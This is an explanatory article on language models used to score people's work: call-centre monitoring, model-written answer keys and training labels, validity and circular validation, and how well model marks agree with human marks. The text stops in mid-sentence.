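# When language models set the standard for scoring people

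## How a model's output becomes the standard for a person's score

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Schools, employers and test makers now use language models to score people. The models mark essays and exam answers, rate phone calls and grade the tasks that volunteers complete in experiments. Scoring means comparing a person's work with a reference standard, such as an answer key, a specimen answer or an expert's mark. For most of the history of testing, people supplied that standard. Now a language model often does, which makes it less clear what the score measures.

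Co-op Legal Services, a British firm in the Co-op supermarket and funeral group, advises clients by phone on wills, estates and probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs. Some callers have just lost a relative. On 8 October 2026 the Guardian reported that the firm was running its advisers' calls through a system built on an OpenAI model. According to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a summary of that report by the news site bdnews24, the system records each call, assesses more than 50 aspects of it and sends pass or fail scores to managers, who use them to evaluate staff. The firm had introduced the system about two months earlier for dozens of staff, partly to improve sales.

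A whistleblower called the arrangement "oppressive and dystopian". One adviser, speaking anonymously, said compliance checks used to be occasional, whereas the software follows every word for several hours a day. The Co-op said it did not recognise the criticism and that the tool supports staff and makes no decisions. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that each call gets a percentage score and that, according to the firm, reviewing all conversations helps it coach staff, meet its duties to the solicitors' regulator and keep the service empathetic. The firm also said it had received no formal complaint or grievance about the system. Two months without a grievance from a few dozen employees is weak evidence that they are content, especially when at least one of them would talk to a newspaper only anonymously.

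The point that the tool makes no decisions is relevant to who is responsible, but it doesn't establish what the score means. A manager who arranges coaching because a call scored 58% is treating the percentage as a fact about the adviser. That is reasonable only if the 50-odd checks pick out good advice and the model applies them roughly as a competent listener would. In its replies, the company gave reasons for reviewing every call but no figures on either condition.

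The Co-op is not unusual. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents to a survey of UK telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the sentiment of the conversation.

### Judge, author and labeller

The Co-op's system is a model judge, meaning a language model prompted to score or rank work, in this case work done by people. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gives a more detailed example. In this randomised experiment, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded participants' written answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with the marks for each. Where a participant proposed several actions, the model had to find every one and score each separately on three criteria. The researchers told it not to apply cut-offs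 or choose a best action. Ordinary code then combined the scores into a single solution mark from 0 to 4, using rules the researchers had fixed in advance. Anyone can rerun that arithmetic, but the model still judges whether a proposal deserves a high or low score on each criterion.

According to *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), machine marking goes back to Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, and for most of the time since, developers have had to fit a scoring program to hundreds or thousands of human-marked essays for each essay question. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) explain how prompted language models differ from these older programs in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The older programs predict the mark a human would give, so their scores can be defended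 by tracing them back to human marks. A prompted language model has no such link unless its users train it further on human marks. It applies a rubric using whatever it absorbed from its training text, which its users usually know little about.

A model can also set the standard without marking anything, by writing the answer key or specimen answer. The marker, human or machine, then gives credit for matching it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions with no solution, the official solution or a false one. The official solution brought the models' marks closer to the human marks, while the false one pushed them further away, although the models still ranked the answers in much the same order. The answers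 came from GPT-3.5, an older language model, so the study does not estimate how marking would go in a classroom. It does show that these models relied on the key they received even when its physics was wrong. An error in a model-written key can therefore make every candidate who got the question right lose marks.

The third possibility is harder to see from outside. Running a large model on every script is expensive, so a testing organisation may have one mark a stock of essays once, then use those marks to train a small program that is cheaper to run. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, tried this on essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with about 8 billion adjustable parameters, on 1,559 essays that people had marked. Llama then marked the remaining 14,035 essays in the training set, and the researchers trained two much smaller programs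 on the combined set. They measured the results with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of marks match exactly and 0 when they match no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. ELECTRA, the smaller program, reached 0.658 when trained only on the 1,559 human-marked essays, 0.809 with Llama's marks added and 0.813 when people had marked everything. For ModernBERT, the larger program, Llama's marks were a less complete substitute for human ones. They raised its score from 0.799 to 0.817, but it reached 0.844 when people had marked nine-tenths of the essays.

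People also marked the 10,402 test essays, so North and Ormerod could check the shortcut against human marks. An organisation that has a model label its data to avoid paying markers may have no human-marked essays to check against. Llama plays no direct part when ELECTRA scores a pupil, but it supplied nine-tenths of the marks ELECTRA was trained on. Developers can also have a model write the training essays. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports that, on one collection of language learners' writing, scorers trained on model-written essays did about as well as those trained on real ones.

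### What a score has to mean

The quality that a score is meant to capture, such as writing ability, knowledge of physics or empathy, is called its construct. Nobody observes a construct directly, so someone has to infer it from the sample of behaviour a test provides. Reliability and validity, which people often confuse, describe how well this works. A score is reliable if the same work gets the same mark from a different marker, or from the same marker on a different day. Validity concerns what people can justifiably conclude from the mark.

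Most testing specialists still start from the account of validity in Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Because validity applies to interpretations of a score rather than to the test, one can ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the Co-op software's output, but it makes little sense to ask whether the software itself is valid. One such interpretation is that an adviser who averages 80% looks after bereaved clients better than one who averages 60%. The body of evidence for an interpretation of this kind is its construct validity.

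*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a later way of organising the evidence, which treats validation as a chain of inferences that can break at any link. For the Co-op, the percentage would have to reflect how the adviser handled that call, and the adviser's other calls of the same sort would have to score similarly. A high score would also have to go with good service to actual clients, which the recording alone may not reveal, since bad advice on probate can take months to come to light. Finally, the chain as a whole would have to be strong enough to justify whatever the manager does next. Evidence for one link doesn't support the others. Even if a model follows its checklist perfectly, its scores won't help managers if the checklist has little to do with good advice.

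Messick named two ways in which scores go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that an assistant in Burger King's American restaurants can detect whether staff say "please", "thank you" and "welcome". A courtesy score based on those three phrases would miss tone, patience and whether the customer got the right order. The company says the aim is to help managers understand service patterns, not to score employees for particular phrases.

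The other threat is irrelevant variance, differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. It can lower or raise scores. A physics exam in difficult English lowers the marks of candidates who know the physics but read English slowly, and a reading test raises the marks of pupils who already know its passage. Messick's description of irrelevant variance includes the phrase "excess reliable variance", and the word *reliable* matters for machine marking because a judge that always rewards a certain turn of phrase will give consistent marks that are partly marks for the phrase.

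As Messick noted, what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, polished wording may be part of what an examiner wants in an essay, but it is mostly irrelevant in a physics answer or a bereavement call. A school or employer has to decide whether polish is relevant before it can say whether a judge's preference for it is a fault.

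### What an expert's mark can settle

The natural way to check a machine's mark is to compare it with an expert's mark for the same work, and testing organisations take care to ensure that their experts mark well. Casabianca and colleagues describe the routine, in which raters train on annotated examples and qualify before they start. The work they then mark includes some responses that already have an agreed score, so that supervisors can see whether their marking drifts.

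Experts still differ in the marks they give. Yeadon and colleagues had three physicists mark the 1,151 school and textbook answers, using the question and the correct answer. Most items were worth only one or two marks. All three markers agreed on 76.7% of the items, two agreed on another 20.5%, and each gave a different mark on the remaining 2.8%. Essays leave far more room to disagree. One expert's mark is thus an estimate of the average mark a large pool of qualified markers would give, and a machine that differs from the expert by a mark may be closer to that average. A comparison with expert marks therefore cannot establish a machine's accuracy more precisely than the variation in those marks allows.

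Averaging ten markers' scores removes most of the luck of which marker a student gets. It does not remove a preference that all ten share, such as one for confident openings or for the accent of the region where they trained. Agreement between a machine and a panel of experts, which later marking studies measure in detail, is therefore evidence about validity but not a substitute for it.

The human marks also need to measure the same thing as the machine's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines research that uses model judges to grade machine-written text, where correlation with human ratings has become the main argument for trusting the judge. It compares three papers that tested judges on the same set of human-rated summaries. Only one gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used, and the rating scales also varied, with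 some running from 1 to 3 and others from 1 to 100. A high correlation under these conditions shows that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but it is much less clear what either set measures.

Still, expert marks are hard to replace because people produce them without consulting the model. A school that checks a model judge against a model-written key loses that independence.

### An illustrative equation

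A simple formula helps to keep the possible faults of a machine mark apart. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no real judge follows it exactly:

machine mark = a + b × quality + c × style match + error

Quality is what the mark is meant to measure, on the same scale as the marks. Style match, from 0 to 1, is how much the text resembles typical model output, whatever its quality. The constant *a* shifts everybody's mark up or down. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a large shift, with GPT-6 Sol marking 56 student projects an average of 48.1 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants. The coefficient *b* is how far the mark moves when quality moves by one point. If *b* is below 1 and *a* is above 0, the judge can mark weak work too high and strong work too low, which is called score compression. The coefficient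 *c* is how many points the judge adds for a full style match, and *error* is the part of the mark that changes from one run to the next.

If *a* is 0, *b* is 1, *c* is 10 and the error is 0, two essays of equal quality, each worth 60 marks, can get different scores. The first is written in a plain, slightly idiosyncratic style, has a style match of 0.2 and gets 60 + 10 × 0.2 = 62. The second reads much like a chatbot's, has a style match of 0.8 and gets 60 + 10 × 0.8 = 68. With a pass mark of 65, the first writer would fail and the second would pass.

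Marking both essays a hundred times and averaging the results would reduce the random error but not the 6 marks, so a reliability test cannot detect them. A comparison with human markers may miss them too. If most good writers in a sample also write like a chatbot, the judge's marks will closely track the experts' marks even though some of the credit is for style. Estimating *c* requires varying the style while holding quality fixed.

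How *c* gets into a score depends on what the model did. If the model was the judge, *c* comes from its preferences. If the model wrote the key, *c* comes from the key's wording, as when a candidate makes the right point in words that the marker does not recognise as the same point. A small program trained on a large model's marks can pick up *c* along with everything else in them, and it keeps applying *c* after the organisation has stopped using the large model.

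## Answer keys and training labels written by a model

When a language model writes the answer key, a candidate's mark depends on how closely their answer resembles the model's. A teacher or testing company gives the model the exam question, and the model writes a reference answer. A program then compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer, and a fixed rule turns the result into a mark. Most of the problems come from the comparison, which programs make by counting shared words, comparing numerical summaries of the two texts, or asking a language model how close the texts are.

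### Turning closeness into a mark

Word counting, the oldest method, represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers recording how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that few answers contain, so "acceleration" counts for more than "the". An embedding is also a vector, but a language model produces it from the whole text, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. An embedding can therefore place "speed" and "rate" close together, while a word count treats them as unrelated. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (Ito and Ma, 2025) describes an earlier marking program, GradeAid, that combines both kinds of vector and uses a regression formula to turn them into a grade.

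The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

The numerator multiplies each entry of u by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so writing an answer out twice doesn't raise its score. With word counts, the result is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. The mark can then simply be the similarity multiplied by the marks available.

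A language model can also compare the texts directly, without a formula. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a student's answer and the instructor's "optimal answer" and asked how close they were, on a six-step scale from "very close" to "very distant". The top category earned full marks and the bottom one none, with the rest evenly spaced, so "close" was worth 80%. The researchers left out the exam question because the model sometimes neglected the optimal answer when they included it. The procedure would be the same if a model had written the optimal answers.

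In one of their examples, a student correctly explained the difference between two ways of grouping data points. GPT-3.5 rated the answer "very close" but praised the student for two claims that were not in it, so a verdict may reveal little about the comparison behind it. Ito and Ma try to make such verdicts more dependable by having three models mark each answer separately and give reasons. A further prompt then merges their verdicts through a simulated debate. All three models still receive the same reference answer.

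### A right answer that scores below a weaker one

In this invented example, an exam asks why two balls of different mass, dropped from the same height in a vacuum, land together. The model writes this key: "Gravity pulls the heavier ball harder, but its greater mass resists acceleration, so both fall at the same rate." Leaving out small words such as "the" and "so", the key has 12 different words. Since no word occurs twice, the cosine between the key and a student's answer is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word totals.

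| Candidate's answer | Words shared with the key | Cosine similarity | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gravity pulls the heavier ball harder, so both fall at the same rate." | 8 of 8 | 8 / √(12 × 8) = 0.82 | 8.2 |
| "Potential energy lost equals kinetic gained, so mass cancels and speed depends only on height." | 1 of 11 | 1 / √(12 × 11) = 0.09 | 0.9 |
| "Gravity pulls the heavier ball harder, but its greater mass resists acceleration, so both fall at different rates." | 11 of 12 | 11 / √(12 × 12) = 0.92 | 9.2 |

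The energy answer gets less than one mark, but it is correct and complete. If speed depends only on height, the balls have the same speed all the way down. The first answer gets eight marks, although it omits a necessary step. Without that step, the harder pull would make the heavier ball land first. The third answer gets the highest mark, although its conclusion is wrong.

Embeddings would probably narrow the gap, because all three answers are about falling objects. But the calculation still measures distance from one explanation and doesn't check whether an argument is coherent. A language model that reads both answers can do better, though it can also miss errors. Schneider and colleagues added a sentence about a third grouping method to an answer, once with the word "minimum" and once with "maximum", and GPT-3.5 gave both versions the same rating. That model dates from 2023, and newer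 ones may well catch the contradiction.

A similar mismatch appears in answers to real exam questions. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, gave language models the questions that Japanese 14- and 15-year-olds sat in the 2022 national assessment. They scored each open answer from 0 to 1 by the characters it shared with the official answer, and two of the researchers also marked the answers by hand. In science, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.521 for overlap and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.324, yet the human markers accepted 45% of Claude's answers and 70% of Gemini's. There were only ten open science questions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, and the answers came from models rather than pupils. Still, the overlap score ranked the two models in the opposite order from the human markers, which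 makes it a poor substitute for marking.

The official Japanese key is better than a single specimen answer. For each question, the assessment's report lists the conditions a correct answer must meet, the types of answer pupils gave, whether each type counts as correct and what share of roughly 900,000 pupils gave it. Officials could compile that list because they had the pupils' answers, whereas a model that writes a key before the exam has to predict them. If the model wrote several acceptable answers and pupils were marked against the closest, the energy answer would count as correct if the model had included it.

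In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, false solutions left the ranking of candidates much the same. Even when an error in the answer key has so little effect on the ranking, it can push people below a fixed pass mark.

People who have consulted the model that wrote the key also gain an advantage. A chatbot that explains falling balls by forces in the key will often do the same for a pupil who asks it for help with revision. That pupil learns the key's line of argument and much of its vocabulary, while a pupil who learned the energy argument from a textbook doesn't. This is separate from self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour text like its own, because simply counting the words an answer shares with the key would also reward the first pupil.

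### The case for model-written keys

These problems are most acute in situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff. Test-takers read a description of a situation, often at work, and choose the best of several responses. The right answer can't be calculated, so it has to come from experts, a theory or some other source that the test's users are willing to trust.

Cost is the simplest argument for letting a model write the answer key. Developers traditionally interview people to collect realistic situations, write the responses, recruit experts to choose the best ones and then try the test on volunteers. Krumm, Thiel and colleagues turned to ChatGPT for this reason in *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds*, and studied the items it wrote with 419 participants. *AI as a Partner in Assessment* reports the same approach with ERNIE 4.0, a Chinese model, which wrote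 items on managing emotions both from scratch and by adapting existing ones. With a model, a developer can cover many more situations than a panel could in the same time, or produce a new version of a test whose answers have leaked.

A second argument is that cheap keys have worked before. *Can you crowdsource expertise?* compared expert-written keys for three situational judgement tests with keys averaged from online workers' ratings. The keys correlated at 0.88 to 0.94, and 30 to 40 workers were enough to estimate the experts' judgement on most items. Individual workers were much less dependable, especially on the medical test, where their classifications matched the experts' only 61% of the time. Averaging helped because different workers made different mistakes. Forty answers from one model are likely to repeat the same mistake, so the study is a better reason to check a cheap key against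 experts than to trust a model's key unchecked.

Models also do well on tests scored with keys that people wrote. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots could outscore people on a test with an unpublished key based on the judgements of 109 experts. The chatbots are unlikely to have memorised an unpublished key, so this is good evidence that a model's view of the best response often matches the experts'.

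How good an answer key needs to be depends on what the test is for. Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, found signs that keys from highly experienced experts predict performance better than keys from a crowd or from people who currently do the job. If so, a model that reproduces the common view of the best response could miss what the most experienced people know.

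The third attraction is consistency. A model can apply one definition to thousands of items, although it will apply a mistaken definition just as consistently. Experts have also rated model-written items favourably. *Can AI Write MCQs?* reports that 27 nurse educators rated ChatGPT's multiple-choice questions slightly above those written by educators, with clear differences on three of eight qualities, including the relevance of the scenario. But a question that experts rate highly can still fail to separate nurses who know the material from nurses who don't, and finding out whether it does requires people to sit the test.

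### Five emotional intelligence tests by ChatGPT

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave people tests whose questions and answers ChatGPT-4 had written. They started from five published situational judgement tests. In two of them, test-takers identify the emotion a person in a short scenario is feeling, and in the other three they choose the best way to handle their own or someone else's emotions. The right answers came from experts for one of these tests and from psychological theories for the others. In the conflict scenarios, for example, a theory of conflict management determines when compromise or avoidance is the best response.

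ChatGPT-4 first took the original tests. The researchers gave it the correct answers to the questions it had missed, then prompted it to write new items and define their correct answers. They revised the prompts until the items had the required form, such as the right mix of strategies among the options. The paper does not describe a panel of experts answering the new items independently. To check for copying, the researchers had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones, and 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original.

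In five further studies, 467 people in Britain and the United States each took the original and the ChatGPT version of one test, in random order and without knowing that AI had written one of them. They also took a vocabulary test and another emotional intelligence test. Average scores were almost identical, at 62% for the originals and 63% for the ChatGPT versions. A statistical test confirmed that any overall difference in difficulty was negligible, but the results for individual tests were less reassuring.

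| Test | Average score, original | Average score, ChatGPT version | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions (STEM-B) | 69% | 93% | 0.35 |
| Understanding emotions (STEU-B) | 63% | 62% | 0.42 |
| Blended emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | 68% | 47% | 0.27 |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | 54% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Managing others' emotions at work (GECo) | 54% | 49% | 0.42 |

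One new version was far too easy and another much harder than its original, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the average of the five tests. But an employer would use only one test. Someone who got 69% on the original STEM-B could be as able as someone who got 93% on the new version.

The average correlation between versions was 0.46, well short of what we would expect from two interchangeable forms of a test, which should rank people in nearly the same order. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the original tests, because a noisy test cannot correlate strongly with anything. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a test's items relate to each other on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.6 for four of the five originals and four of the five new versions. But ChatGPT's test of understanding emotions had an alpha of only 0.11, against 0.41 for the original,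 so its 19 items had very little in common.

The new tests also correlated slightly less with the other emotional intelligence test, at 0.24 against 0.32 for the originals. The study could neither confirm that this difference was real nor rule it out. *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a University of Geneva press release, quotes Schlegel as saying that the new tests are as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. The paper, however, found statistical equivalence only for average difficulty, and it concludes that ChatGPT-4 can supply a first pool of items but cannot replace pilot and validation studies.

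The answer key is the weak point. On several items of the new blended-emotions test, very few people chose the option keyed as correct. The average score doesn't show whether those items were hard or the key was wrong. Independent experts could find out by answering the items without seeing the key.

ChatGPT-4 averaged 79% on the original tests, so it disagreed with the published keys on about a fifth of the questions. This gives a rough idea of how often its own keys might be wrong. If the researchers had used its uncorrected answers as the key, a person who agreed with the experts and theorists on everything would have scored around 79%, while a person who copied ChatGPT-4 would have scored 100%. A model may do better on questions it writes itself, since it can pick clear-cut situations. Copying a different chatbot might also give an advantage, because the six models Schlegel and colleagues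 tested, from five companies, largely did well and badly on the same items.

Developers could also have models take a test in place of a human pilot group. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers to an existing questionnaire with answers generated by models. In the part about personal computers, people chose the lowest answer category in 21.5% of responses, and the models chose it in 0.18%. Developers relying on the models' answers would have merged the two lowest categories and written only harder items. The human answers showed that all the categories worked and that the questionnaire needed easier items too. The models were more useful for flagging individual items for review, where their results largely agreed with those from people.

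### When the model labels the training data

North and Ormerod used a large model's marks to train smaller essay-scoring programs. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, used this approach to predict people's empathy from their writing. Participants in the datasets had read news stories about harm to people or nature, written a short essay in response and rated themselves from 1 to 7 on six feelings, such as sympathy and tenderness. Each person's average rating was their empathy score. Hasan and colleagues suspected that many participants had rated themselves carelessly, so they had Llama 3 and GPT-4o rate the same six feelings from the essays.

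When the model's score differed from the participant's by more than a set threshold, the researchers replaced the participant's score with the model's in the training data. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the mixture. They kept the participants' own scores for the test essays, so the system still had to predict what people had reported about themselves.

Replacing people's scores in the training data with Llama's helped when the researchers did it sparingly. On one combination of datasets, the correlation with people's scores was 0.536 with no replacements, 0.589 when the researchers replaced only scores that differed from Llama's by more than four points, and 0.483 when they replaced every score. Adding new essays that Llama had scored also helped, slightly more than adding the same essays with people's scores.

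Establishing whether the participants' scores were wrong is harder. Hasan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Llama and GPT-4o agreed with each other at 0.80, but with the participants at only 0.27 and 0.19. The researchers take this as a sign that the participants' scores are noisy. The results could equally mean that both models respond to the same features of the text and that those features are a poor guide to what the writer felt. One participant wrote of heartbreak over children killed in a war but reported the lowest possible empathy, while the models gave the essay more than 6 out of 7. The participant may have clicked without reading, or may have written what seemed appropriate while feeling little.

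Three of the paper's authors looked at the 20 essays where the model's score and the participant's own rating differed most, and chose the better score without knowing its source. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 of them. But they were judging how much empathy the essay expressed, whereas the participants had rated how they felt. Text may not reveal how someone felt, which is a problem for any empathy score based on it. The check also covered only the most extreme cases, where participants are most likely to have answered carelessly.

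### Circular validation

Hasan and colleagues kept people's own scores for the test. If they had used Llama's labels there too, the results would have looked better but been less informative. Developers normally test a program on examples it has not seen in training. This catches a program that has merely memorised its examples, but not a mistake that the labeller makes in both the training and test sets.

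Suppose a model's label for each essay is the true score plus an error that depends on how many emotional words the essay contains. Suppose too that the errors have the same variance as the true scores and are unrelated to them. A small program that learns the labels perfectly will also learn the errors. On new essays labelled by the same model, its scores will have a correlation of 1 with the labels but only 0.71 with the true scores. The second correlation is 1 / √(1 + k), where k is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true scores, which is 1 here. Testing on ten times as many essays would not change either correlation, and the developer would see only the first.

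This validation is circular because the test measures agreement with the standard that produced the scores. Having a different model label the test essays reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies can make the same errors. Llama and GPT-4o agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the people who wrote the essays.

A developer can avoid relying on models alone by having people independently score some of the test material, but average agreement can hide disagreement on individual criteria. *Measure what Matters* (2025) describes situational judgement items that a model wrote for testing AI systems, with another model prompt checking their quality. A psychologist and a patrol officer checked a subset using the same criteria. Their agreement with the model averaged about 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, but ranged from 0 (no better than chance)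 to 1 (perfect agreement) across individual criteria.

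## How closely model judges agree with human markers

A model judge's apparent agreement with human markers depends partly on the measure, because common measures can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

### Four measures on ten essays

Suppose a teacher marks ten essays from 0 to 5 and gives them 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Two model judges mark the same essays. Judge A gives every essay a 3. Judge B gives each essay one mark less than the teacher did, so its ranking matches the teacher's.

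Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from both markers. Judge A matches the teacher on the four essays worth 3, which is 40%, and Judge B never matches. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two marks. Judge A's gaps add up to 8 over ten essays, an error of 0.8, while Judge B is always one mark out, an error of 1. Judge A does better on both measures even though it gives every essay a 3 without reading it. Giving every essay a middling mark produces a low average error whenever most human marks are near the middle, as they often are.

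Rank correlation compares the order in which two markers place the essays. With no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of essays and d is the gap between an essay's positions in the two orders. If a judge orders five essays correctly except for swapping the best two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Judge B scores a perfect 1. Judge A has no order to compare, so its ρ is undefined. A high correlation doesn't mean that the marks are close, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. A judge that took 30 marks off everybody would still score 1.

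Quadratic weighted kappa takes account of both order and level. Its formula is

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of possible marks, and Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays with mark i from the human and mark j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if we shuffled the machine's marks among the essays at random. The weight w makes a two-mark gap count four times as much as a one-mark gap. Since (K − 1)² cancels, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected after shuffling. Judge A gave all ten essays a 3, so shuffling leaves its average squared gap at 1.2 and its kappa is 0. Judge B's average squared gap is 1, compared with 3.4 expected after shuffling, so its kappa is 1 − 1/3.4 = 0.71.

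| | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (everyone gets 3) | 40% | 0.8 | undefined | 0 |
| Judge B (right order, one mark low) | 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.71 |

According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing organisations generally accept a kappa above 0.70 for automated scoring and regard one above 0.80 as strong. But kappa depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If the teacher had given one 2, eight 3s and one 4, Judge B would still score every essay one mark below the teacher, yet its kappa would fall to 0.29. This makes it hard to compare a kappa from a mixed-ability group of pupils with one from a group of similar ability.

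Li and colleagues collected 65 studies of language models marking essays, dating from 2022 to August 2025, and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, most above 0.30. Most of these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their typical result is out of date.

### 761 psychology assignments

Most marking studies try one model with one prompt at one institution. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) varied all three. They collected 761 assignments that psychology students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had submitted for their degrees, each marked out of 100 by university staff. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same work.

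The researchers wrote 27 versions of the prompt by combining three options for each of three choices. The prompt could include no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries or the university's full rubric. It could give no information about typical marks, the share of work in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle. It could ask for a mark straight away, for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class first. They tried every version on 153 assignments, chose the one with the smallest error for each model and tested it on the other 608. Error here is root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between the model's and human marks, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

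| University | Test assignments | Best kappa | Best rank correlation | Smallest root mean squared error | Error if everyone got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.68 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.48 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 0.43 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the human marks because a marker who gave everyone the average would have that root mean squared error. At Nottingham, the best machine marks beat this baseline by 0.3 of a mark, while GPT-5.4 and Claude, with errors of 7.6 each, did worse than it. Their marks still contained information about quality, since they ranked the assignments much better than chance. But without the baseline, a typical error of about seven marks out of 100 would make the models seem more accurate than they were.

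Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment, so they used earlier research for comparison, in which pairs of markers on a British psychology degree correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 in compulsory units. The best rank correlation between model and human marks was within that range at Cambridge, at the bottom of it at Nottingham, and below it at Manchester Metropolitan. Model and human marks fell in the same degree class between about a third and 63% of the time. ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that supported the project, described this as below the threshold for confident deployment and advised universities to keep human authority over final marks.

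### Marks that bunch in the middle

All three models showed score compression at all three universities. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) checks for compression by comparing the standard deviations of the machine and human marks. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the standard deviation of the machine marks was 46% to 83% of that of the human marks.

The slope of a line fitted through the marks shows the effect more directly. It is the average rise in the machine mark for each one-point rise in the human mark. The slope was 0.27 for the three models' combined marks and between 0.25 and 0.30 for each model. Two assignments that human markers gave 55 and 75 would therefore typically get machine marks about five points apart. On average, machine marks were 1.7 points below human marks for work that people had marked between 60 and 64, 11.6 points above for work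 below 50, and 11.9 points below for first-class work (70 and above).

Noise in the human marks explains some of this. An assignment with a mark of 45 is more likely than most to have had a harsh marker, so even a perfect judge would tend to mark it higher. If marker errors are random, the slope for a perfect judge equals the correlation between two human markers. The lowest correlation in the range from earlier research would give a slope of 0.47, well above 0.27. Unless marking at these universities was much noisier than in that research, the models were compressing marks, meaning that the coefficient on quality in the illustrative equation for a machine mark was well below 1.

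### Why averaging and rescaling failed

Averaging several judges' marks reduces error when the judges make different mistakes. Here all three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. When all three give about 62 to an essay the human marked 75, their average is also about 62. The best average was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model at every university. But averaging avoided the need to know beforehand which model would be best, which differed between universities.

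Rerunning a model didn't help either, because its marks barely changed over five runs. Agreement between the models wasn't a sign of accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where the models agreed least with the human markers.

There is a reading of the shared errors that is kinder to the models. Each error is the distance from one person's mark, so if that person was unusually generous, three accurate models would all seem too harsh together. Without a second human mark, Corsi and colleagues could not rule this out. Research on judges of machine-written text does suggest that shared mistakes are real. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three different companies, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated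 at 0.56. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

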